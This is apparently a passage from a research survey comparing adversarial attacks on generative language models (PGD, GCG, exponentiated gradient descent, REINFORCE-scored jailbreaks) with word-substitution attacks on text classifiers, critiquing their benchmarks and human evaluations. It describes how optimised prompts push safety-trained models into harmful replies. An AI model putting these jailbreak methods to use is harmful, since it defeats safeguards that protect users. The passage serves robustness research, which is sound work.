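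That conclusion is plausible, but the ablation doesn't isolate the relaxation completely, because PGD also returns to its best text so far when progress stalls, and the researchers left this feature on throughout. The evidence for the entropy projection is thin. The projection lowered the average loss by 0.007, which is less than the standard error of either average (0.010 and 0.009).

### Multiplying the weights instead of projecting them

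Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, replaced the additive step and the simplex projection with a multiplicative update. If $p_j$ is the weight of token $j$, $g_j$ the derivative of the loss with respect to it and $\eta$ the step size, the new weight is

$$p_j' = \frac{p_j\, e^{-\eta g_j}}{\sum_k p_k\, e^{-\eta g_k}}.$$

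The exponential is always positive, so no weight can become negative, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1. Suppose the weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and $\eta g$ is (0.5, −0.5, 0). The update multiplies the weights by 0.61, 1.65 and 1, and dividing by the new total gives about (0.38, 0.52, 0.10). With the same numbers, PGD would subtract 0.5 from the first weight and add 0.5 to the second, giving (0.1, 0.8, 0.1).

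Dividing by the total is a projection onto the simplex if the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Biswas and colleagues present this approach as a way to avoid projection, so the difference is partly one of terminology.

The new update also avoids GBDA's weak gradients for unlikely tokens. It changes the logarithm of each weight by $-\eta g_j$ plus a constant shared by all tokens, however small the weight is. The weight of an unlikely token with a favourable gradient can therefore grow steadily, although a tiny weight needs many steps to become the largest. Unlike PGD's projection, the update never brings a positive weight to exactly zero. Biswas and colleagues add penalty terms to concentrate the weights. They show that the largest weight at each position rises with these terms, but not how much the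 terms contribute to the success rate.

They also give a theorem that, for a smooth loss and small enough steps, the weights approach a point where the gradient is zero. This can't be right as stated. If the loss were a weighted sum of the weights, its gradient would be the same everywhere and could be nonzero, yet the update would still settle at a corner of the simplex. The proof relies on an established result for constrained problems, which supports the weaker claim that the weights approach a point from which no small permitted move lowers the loss to first order. Biswas and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't cover the version they used in the experiments, which adds the Adam optimiser. The theorem also doesn't cover the loss after the attacker has turned the weights into tokens.

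An extended version, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025), compares the attacks' success rates on 200 requests. A reply counted as harmful only if two separate judge models both labeled it harmful.

| Victim | PGD | GCG | Exponentiated gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 8.5% | 13.5% | 20.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 29.5% | 25.5% | 31.5% |
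| Mistral | 46.0% | 49.5% | 60.0% |
| Falcon | 25.0% | 47.5% | 50.5% |
| MPT | 24.5% | 43.0% | 45.5% |

Exponentiated gradient descent did best on all five models. Its lead over GCG on Falcon and MPT was 2.5 to 3 points, which could be due to chance, but GCG took far longer to run.

The comparison is less fair to PGD. Its original code was not public, so Biswas and colleagues wrote their own version and used a much smaller step size than Geisler's group did. They also ran every attack for the same number of steps, which favours GCG because each of its steps takes much more computation. PGD's main advantage is that it can take many steps with little computation each. The table therefore doesn't show that PGD is weaker than GCG for a given amount of computation. It is better evidence for the multiplicative update over PGD, since both ran for the same number of steps with similar computation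 per step, though the doubts about PGD's step size remain.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the finished texts on models they had not optimised them for, with limited success on the newer commercial models.

### Scoring the model's own replies

All the attacks so far in this section try to make one fixed reply likely, but the model can begin with the chosen words and then continue harmlessly. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) describes a case in which the model had a more than 60% chance of opening as the attacker wanted but went on to give a harmless answer. So a lower loss doesn't mean a stronger attack, and a developer who relied on such attacks would overestimate the model's safety.

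Their alternative is to let the model write its own replies during the attack and have a judge model score them. The attacker maximises the expected score $R(y)$ over the replies $y$ that the model might give. Sampling a reply has no derivative, but the probability of a reply does, and REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, makes use of this:

$$\nabla_X\, \mathbb{E}_y[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_y\big[R(y)\,\nabla_X \log p(y \mid c, X)\big].$$

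To reduce noise, the researchers subtract from each reply's score the average score of the other replies. If three replies score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights in the gradient are 0.75, −0.3 and −0.45, so the attack makes the first reply more likely and the other two less likely. At the start, every sampled reply may score close to zero and provide little guidance, so the researchers also include the old fixed reply among the samples. The fixed-reply loss is the special case in which that reply is the only sample and always scores 1.

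The new objective changes only what the attacker optimises, so it works with both PGD and GCG. Geisler and colleagues tested all four combinations of objective and optimiser on models from 2023 and 2024, using 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. A judge model evaluated up to 512 tokens of each reply.

| Victim | PGD, fixed reply | PGD, REINFORCE | GCG, fixed reply | GCG, REINFORCE |
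|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 56% | 82% | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 54% | 84% | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17% | 22% | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57% | 69% | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 87% | 94% | 86% | 95% |

With a fixed reply, PGD averages 54% and GCG 55%, although each is clearly better on one of the Llama models. REINFORCE raises the averages to 70% for PGD and 80% for GCG, so in this experiment the objective mattered more than the choice between relaxation and discrete search. PGD improved with REINFORCE on all five models, but its five-point gain on Llama 2 could be chance.

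GCG's lead under REINFORCE may be partly due to the choice of judges. GCG optimised against the same judge used for the final scoring, while PGD optimised against a smaller one to save memory. Optimising against a judge can produce attacks that exploit its particular errors, and only GCG could have benefited from this in the final score. The researchers checked random examples and found no systematic problem of this kind.

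These results also help explain the low figures that Biswas and colleagues reported. On Vicuna 1.5, PGD succeeded 87% of the time in one test and 29.5% in the other. A poor reimplementation of PGD can't be the whole explanation, because GCG fell just as far, from 86% to 25.5%. The stricter judging and the different requests probably account for much of the gap. (PGD's 87% here matches its result on Vicuna 1.3 in 2024 only by coincidence, since that test used pattern matching and a time limit.)

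### Relaxation and discrete search in the 2026 comparisons

By 2026 there were dozens of attacks of this kind, and most papers had tested their own under different conditions. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 of them with equal computing budgets. It is mainly about a system in which AI agents write and test new attack algorithms, starting from the existing ones. The task is to make a model produce a random sequence of tokens, so the score is a loss rather than a success rate, and lower is better. The table shows the average over five models and the result on Llama 2 alone.

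| Attack | Type | Average loss | Loss on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent-designed attack | Relaxation | 1.85 | 4.49 |
| Best untuned GCG variant | Discrete search | 3.23 | 3.41 |
| GCG after automatic tuning | Discrete search | 3.26 | 3.05 |
| GCG | Discrete search | 4.43 | 4.15 |
| PGD | Relaxation | 4.44 | 3.54 |
| ADC | Relaxation | 4.47 | 6.63 |
| GBDA | Relaxation | 11.01 | 12.15 |

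Without tuning, PGD and GCG perform about equally well, as they did in 2024. PGD ranks ninth of the 33 existing attacks, and the eight above it are GCG and other discrete searches. GBDA ranks 24th. The large gap between PGD and GBDA supports the earlier finding that the form of the relaxation matters a lot.

The tie may not hold after tuning. An automatic search for better settings lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26. The researchers tuned 25 attacks, presumably including PGD, but reported final results only for the 12 that did best. PGD is not among them, so it apparently gained less from tuning than they did.

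The agents' best attack is nevertheless a relaxation. It builds on ADC, which starts with weights spread over many tokens and gradually concentrates them, and adds an idea from a variant of GCG. The agents made dozens of versions of this attack but tried the same idea with PGD only once, got a poor result and did not tune it further, so their preference for ADC is only weak evidence against PGD. On Llama 2, ordinary PGD had a lower loss than the agents' best attack.

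This ranking measures how well each method optimises, which doesn't necessarily show how well it works as an attack. To compare all the methods on the same task, the researchers removed parts designed to get past refusals, and they warn that a low-ranked method may still be effective in its intended use. The list of methods includes exponentiated gradient descent and PGD with the REINFORCE objective, but the results table has no row for either.

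*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) tested 14 optimisers on more recent open models: Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. It also gave each optimiser the same compute limit, but used harmful requests instead of random tokens. Two variants of GCG had the best average ranks by loss, PAL at about 3 and MAC at about 3.5. GCG itself averaged about 4.5. GBDA and PEZ, another relaxation method, were near the bottom, and HotFlip was last. Ranking the optimisers by the harmfulness of the replies gave a similar order, with a correlation of 0.90.

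The 14 methods did not include Geisler's PGD, ADC or exponentiated gradient descent. The poor results for relaxation in this test therefore come from methods that had also done badly in *Claudini*, and they provide little evidence about how PGD performs on newer models.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested how much GCG-style searches depend on their gradients. RAL is a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, so it picks candidate swaps at random and uses forward passes to find the good ones. Its average rank was about 5, practically the same as GCG's. The gradient did help PAL, which ranked about two places above RAL, exceeding their 1.48 threshold for a significant difference. But HotFlip, which relies on the gradient's estimates without checking a large set of candidates, came last. Much of the strength of discrete search evidently comes from testing real texts on the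 model.

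## How attacks on classifiers compare with attacks on generative models

The table sets the main attacks side by side. Under "access", "gradients" means white-box access.

| Attack | Victims | Access | What it optimises | What it projects onto | How it returns to tokens | Limits on the text | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Small neural classifiers | Gradients | Single swaps, ranked by gradient | Nothing | Never leaves tokens | For words: similar meaning, same part of speech | Wrong label |
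| BERT-Attack | BERT classifiers | Logits | Word swaps, by greedy search | Nothing | Never leaves tokens | Candidate lists, antonym filter | Wrong label |
| Block-sparse | GPT-2 classifiers | Gradients | Embeddings | Nearest token embeddings | By the projection itself | Distance penalty, similarity threshold | Wrong label |
| T-PGD | BERT-style classifiers and XLNet | Victim's label, proxy's gradients | Perturbation of embeddings | A ball, by restarting | Masked language model | Similarity threshold, antonym filter | Wrong label |
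| TextGrad | BERT-style classifiers | Gradients | Weights for places and candidates | Budget set and simplex | Random sampling | Word budget, candidate lists, fluency term | Wrong label |
| PGD-BERT-Attack | BERT classifiers, LSTM, ESIM | Gradients | Unclear | An undefined "perceptual space" | Not described | Similarity penalty, limits per token | Wrong label |
| GBDA | BERT, GPT-2 and XLM classifiers | Gradients | Scores for the whole vocabulary | Nothing (softmax) | Random sampling | Fluency and similarity penalties | Wrong label |
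| PGD (Geisler and colleagues) | Vicuna, Falcon and other generative models | Gradients | Weights over the whole vocabulary | Simplex, then a limit on spread | After every step, keeping the best text | None on meaning | Pattern matching or a judge model |
| Exponentiated gradient descent | Llama 2, Mistral and other generative models | Gradients | Weights over the whole vocabulary | Simplex, by rescaling | From the optimised weights | None on meaning | Two judge models |
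| GCG | Generative models | Gradients | Single swaps, ranked by gradient and then tested | Nothing | Never leaves tokens | None on meaning | Pattern matching or a judge model |

### One boundary or many

An attack on a classifier usually succeeds if any wrong label gets a higher logit than the correct one. Suppose instead that the attacker wants a generative model to write one particular reply, $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and that the model always picks the likeliest next token. The chosen token's logit $Z$ then has to beat that of every other token in the vocabulary, at every position:

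$$Z_{y_t} > \max_{v \neq y_t} Z_v \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, T.$$

An attack on a classifier trained on AG News, which has four topics, succeeds if it produces any of the three wrong labels. To make a generative model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens give a specific 20-token reply, the attack must make the chosen token score higher than the 31,999 others at each of the 20 positions. If the model samples its tokens, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the token probabilities. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give the reply a probability of only 12%, and reaching 50% would require about 0.966 each.

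Attacking a generative model is easier than it looks, because an attacker rarely needs one exact reply. Many replies would serve the same purpose, and the REINFORCE objective makes use of this by scoring whatever the model writes. Once the model has written the first few tokens of an ordinary phrase, the rest also tend to follow easily.

An attacker can also tell more easily when to stop attacking a classifier, because one forward pass gives the predicted label. With a generative model, the attacker has to generate a reply one token at a time and then have a person or a program evaluate it.

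### What a projection can enforce

PGD needs an allowed set whose nearest point the attacker can compute. An attacker who may write anything in a free part of the prompt has such a set, because the only rule is that each position must hold one token. The simplex describes that rule except for the requirement to end at a corner.

An attacker who alters a review needs a different set, the texts that readers would still give the original label. Nobody has a formula for this set, so attacks on classifiers can't project onto it and instead use substitutes such as candidate lists, word budgets and similarity thresholds. A text can satisfy all of these even if readers would label it differently. TextGrad's projections onto its budget set and simplex are exact, yet readers agreed with the original label of its altered texts less than half the time.

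PGD therefore suits attacks on generative models better, although researchers first developed it for classifiers. The advantage shrinks if the target model's owner filters out prompts that look like gibberish, because the attacker then has to keep the text fluent, which again no simple projection can guarantee.

### How many texts there are to search

Two invented cases illustrate the difference in scale. Suppose an attacker changes exactly 4 words in a 16-word sentence and has 50 candidates for each. There are 1,820 ways to choose the places and 6.25 million ways to fill them:

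$$\binom{16}{4} \times 50^4 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{10}.$$

If the attacker instead fills 20 free positions from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible texts is

$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{90}.$$

At 1,000 texts per second, trying every text would take about four months in the first case and would be impossible on any computer in the second.

No attack tries every combination of swaps, so the number of texts one swap away matters more in practice. In the first case there are 16 × 50 = 800 such texts, few enough to test directly on a small classifier. In the second there are about 640,000, so GCG uses a gradient to shortlist swaps before testing them. The smaller number of candidates in the first case probably helps explain why BERT-Attack, which doesn't use gradients, comes fairly close to T-PGD and TextGrad in several tests.

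The size of the search depends on the attacker's rules, not on the type of victim. GBDA has no candidate lists, so for an AG News text of 43 tokens and BERT's vocabulary of 30,000, it chooses among roughly $3 \times 10^{192}$ texts, far more than in the generative example. A larger search isn't necessarily harder, since it may contain many more texts that work. If only 5 of the 50 candidates for each word preserved the meaning, the number of texts in the first case would fall from 10 billion to about 1.1 million. An attacker could check all of them in less than 20 minutes at the same speed, but might find that none fools the classifier.

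### Why the success rates don't compare

A program can check without error whether a classifier's label has changed, but it may be unclear whether the label should have changed. The share of changed labels is therefore an upper limit on the share of real mistakes.

Some researchers include similarity in the score to account for this. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1: whether the prediction changed, how similar the meanings are according to a trained model, and how similar the texts are letter by letter. A changed label with similarities of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.72. This penalises heavy rewriting, but swapping a single "good" for "bad" in a long review could still score well.

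For a generated reply, a judge has to decide whether the attack worked, and that decision can be wrong. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 10% of harmless ones. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time, the measured rate will be 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. If it succeeds 80% of the time, the measured rate will be 74%, so the judge overstates the weaker attack and understates the stronger one. Differences in judging probably explain part of the gap between the two results for PGD on Vicuna 1.5.

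Large language models do much of this judging. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) describes them as effective but slow and expensive at scale, and tests whether classifiers from the ModernBERT family, modern relatives of BERT, can replace them. The researchers trained these classifiers on labels chosen by a majority vote of language-model judges. An encoder trained this way may repeat the judges' mistakes and, as a BERT-style classifier, may also be vulnerable to the same kinds of attack.

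Success rates for attacks on classifiers and generative models measure different events and have different kinds of error, so a 90% rate on a classifier and a 50% rate on a generative model don't show that the generative model is more robust.

### Do word substitutions preserve meaning?

When anyone tests how an attack affects readers, it is usually the researchers who invented the attack. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran the first large independent check in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They tested TextFooler against BERT and a genetic algorithm against an LSTM. For each combination of attack and dataset, they randomly chose 100 altered texts that had fooled the model and collected ten ratings of each. Raters saw the original beside the altered text and scored, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning.

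TextFooler's texts received an average rating of 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had set for an acceptable text. They avoided asking whether the two texts were "similar", because people tend to say yes when texts share most of their words. The ratings were noisy, with only about five of the ten people choosing the most common answer on average.

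They then tightened TextFooler's rules until people, on average, roughly agreed that the attacks preserved the text's meaning. The vectors of the old and new word had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, the vectors of the two texts at least 0.98, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. The attacked model was a fine-tuned BERT in every case.

| Dataset | Success with the usual rules | Success with the strict rules |
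|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Strict thresholds also rule out some harmless replacements, because the similarity scores are imperfect, so some of the successes lost in these drops may have been valid. The word-level rule had the largest effect. Removing it brought success on IMDB back up to 87.1%, while removing only the sentence-level rule raised it to 45.0%.

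Morris and colleagues also measured the effects of the rules and the search separately. On Rotten Tomatoes, replacing TextFooler's greedy search with the genetic one raised the success rate from 91.1% to 95.0% under the usual rules and from 10.6% to 12.0% under the strict ones. The strict rules lowered the rate by about 80 points with either search. They did not test T-PGD or TextGrad, which came later, but those attacks also mostly beat their rivals by a few points, so small differences in the rules could produce their leads.

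Newer papers still change the search method and the constraints at the same time. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a genetic attack that in the best case cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while the older attack BAE cut it to 27.6%. But the genetic attack also changed nearly twice as many words as BAE and places no constraint on similarity of meaning, so it is unclear how much of its lead comes from better search.

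### The AdvGLUE validation

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, checked the altered texts for AdvGLUE, the collection of adversarial texts that the TextGrad experiments also used. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and applied several filters to the successful texts. The other models also had to misclassify a text, and a text with word-level changes could have no more than 15% of its words altered. Five trained crowd workers then labelled each remaining text, which stayed in the collection only if at least four gave it its original label.

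According to the abstract, "around 90%" of adversarial examples change the meaning or mislead readers. The paper's breakdown doesn't support this, because no reader saw most of the rejected texts. The table shows averages over five word-level attacks, as shares of the successful texts. QQP consists of pairs of questions, and the classifier decides whether both questions have the same meaning.

| Task | Removed automatically | Readers disagreed | Readers chose another label | Kept | Kept, of those that people read |
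|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.6% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 47% |
| MNLI | 80.8% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 29% |
| RTE | 77.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 42% |
| QNLI | 82.1% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 30% |
| QQP | 84.7% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 32% |

Readers thus rejected between 53% and 71% of the altered texts they saw. These figures overstate the effect of the alterations, because requiring four votes out of five would also exclude some unaltered texts. In a preliminary test, the qualified workers correctly labelled 89.2% of ordinary SST-2 sentences and 80.4% of ordinary MNLI pairs. If their mistakes were independent, about 91% of ordinary SST-2 sentences and 75% of ordinary MNLI pairs would pass the four-vote rule, compared with 29% to 47% of the altered texts.

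The automatic filters may have made the sample worse by favouring texts whose label really had changed. If an attack turns a positive sentence into a truly negative one, every good classifier will change its prediction, so the text will easily pass the transfer test, which requires it to fool several models.

Acceptance also depended on the type of attack. On SST-2, readers accepted 78% of the texts from TextBugger, which introduces typing errors, compared with 48% for BERT-Attack and 37% for TextFooler. CompAttack, a white-box attack that optimises in the embedding space and keeps the result close to permitted substitutions, did about as well as BERT-Attack, at 50%. On MNLI, readers accepted 17% of its texts, compared with 20% for BERT-Attack. This is some evidence that using gradients makes little difference to how well an attack preserves meaning.

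### A larger study with ordinary readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) studied the same question in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, using 378 participants, nine word-substitution attacks and more than 3,000 texts. The attacks targeted DistilBERT models, smaller versions of BERT, trained on three sets of reviews. Each participant labelled five altered and five original texts of at most 50 words, and never saw both versions of the same text.

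Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. The paper treats the other 28.14% of altered texts as having changed class for the reader, but people also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered texts. The calculation used earlier for T-PGD allows for these errors and gives a fairer range. About 78% of the altered texts kept their sentiment if the rest all reversed it, or about 56% stayed clear if the rest were merely unclear and people guessed.

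The average combines very different results for individual attacks. Participants labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, which was not significantly lower than for the original texts. Accuracy was 71.1% for BERT-Attack and 55.4% for both BAE and CLARE, the latter two little better than guessing. (Participants gave about 210 answers per attack, so these figures could be off by six or seven points.) BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE take their replacement words from masked language models, whereas TextFooler uses adjusted word vectors. T-PGD and TextGrad also rely on masked language models, although both filter out known antonyms. But accuracy was only 63.5% for PSO, which doesn't use a masked language model, so the source of the words can't fully explain the differences.

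TextFooler's 85.9% is compatible with its poor ratings in 2020 because the two studies measured different things. "A baffling film" doesn't mean the same as "a confusing film with some charm", yet a reader may label both negative. For a sentiment classifier, the label determines whether the attack has exposed a mistake. For a forged news item or a fraudulent message, the meaning matters too. Participants also suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals, which means many adversarial texts would look suspicious even with the right label.

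Dyrmishi and colleagues left out HotFlip because it didn't work with recent BERT models, and none of their nine attacks is a version of PGD. An earlier human evaluation, in *Elephant in the Room* (2020), did include HotFlip. On one set of Yelp reviews, HotFlip's texts scored high on BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, but readers found them poor paraphrases. TextFooler did best overall. Every attack in the comparison owed some of its success to reversing the sentence's sentiment, which the paper likens to cheating.

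Valid attacks are nevertheless possible. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), people looked for word substitutions that would fool a classifier. They found a substantial number that preserved the meaning, using far less computation than the attack algorithms. Their texts were no more natural or faithful to the original sentiment than those of the best algorithms, so the difficulty is partly in the task itself.

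### The same task on both kinds of model

A fair comparison between encoders and generative models needs the same texts, labels and attack. This is possible because a generative model can also classify text, for example by writing the name of a label.

Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) make such a comparison in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, although they aimed to reduce the number of queries. They attacked six models with the same 1,000 texts from each dataset. In the basic version, the attacker removes each word in turn to see which matters most, then replaces important words with synonyms from WordNet. The attacker can read the model's probabilities and change any number of words. The table shows the results for this version. Belde and colleagues count T5, which has both an encoder and a decoder, among the large language models.

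| Victim | Type | Success on IMDB | Words changed | Success on Yelp | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Encoder | 99% | 7% | 98% | 11% |
| DeBERTa | Encoder | 70% | 7% | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-2 | Generative | 90% | 12% | 96% | 12% |
| GPT-Neo | Generative | 98% | 8% | 97% | 11% |
| T5 | Encoder and decoder | 99% | 8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 3 | Generative | 98% | 7% | – | – |

Neither encoders nor generative models are consistently harder to attack. DeBERTa, an encoder, resisted best on IMDB, while T5, a generative model, resisted best on Yelp. Llama 3, the newest of the six models tested, was about as easy to fool on IMDB as DistilBERT. All six had an accuracy between 90% and 94% on IMDB before the attack, so differences in initial accuracy don't explain the results.

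On IMDB, the success rate against GPT-2 ranged from 69% to 99% when Belde and colleagues varied only the method of selecting words. A gap of ten or twenty points between two models may therefore reflect how well one version of the attack suits each model. The texts that fooled T5 on Yelp had a similarity of only 0.76 to the originals, so some of T5's apparent mistakes may not be real ones.

AdvGLUE provides an older comparison, using texts checked by people. On the texts generated by BERT-Attack, average accuracy was 45% for the large BERT, 60% for RoBERTa, 65% for T5, 68% for DeBERTa and 73% for ALBERT. T5's accuracy again falls within the range of the encoders. Wang and colleagues built the texts to fool BERT and RoBERTa, which puts those two at a disadvantage, and the models date from 2021 or earlier.

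The gradient-based attack GBDA was likewise about as effective against GPT-2 as against BERT in its original tests. So the ability to generate text doesn't seem to protect a model used as a classifier. The lower success rates of many attacks on generative models are due more to the different task and to safety training against harmful requests than to the architecture.

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, reach a different conclusion on much weaker evidence. TextFooler fooled their BERT model on 45 of 48 texts but never fooled Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, which they describe as remarkably resilient. But they appear to have attacked Flan-T5 on only seven texts, and an attack that works a third of the time would fail on all seven about 6% of the time. Their BERT model was also only 48% accurate before the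 attack, on a task with two labels, which suggests that something was wrong with the model or the set-up.

The choice of attack can affect the success rate as much as the choice of model. On one dataset in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), TextFooler fooled BERT 66.7% of the time, while A2T fooled it only 25.4% of the time. A comparison based on a single attack, like that of Belde and colleagues, therefore only partly measures robustness.

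In practice, attackers may also have different access to the two kinds of model, even when the task is the same. Belde and colleagues' attack needs the model's probabilities, but a commercial generative model may return only words. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) presents an attack for generative models that uses confidence levels elicited from the model to guide word substitutions. The paper compares this attack with other methods, including SSPAttack, which needs only the label. SSPAttack first replaces enough words to change the label, then restores as many of the originals as it can while keeping the label wrong, and finally looks for closer synonyms for the rest. Another method asks the target model to replace words with synonyms, then checks whether the model misclassifies the result, making up to twenty attempts.
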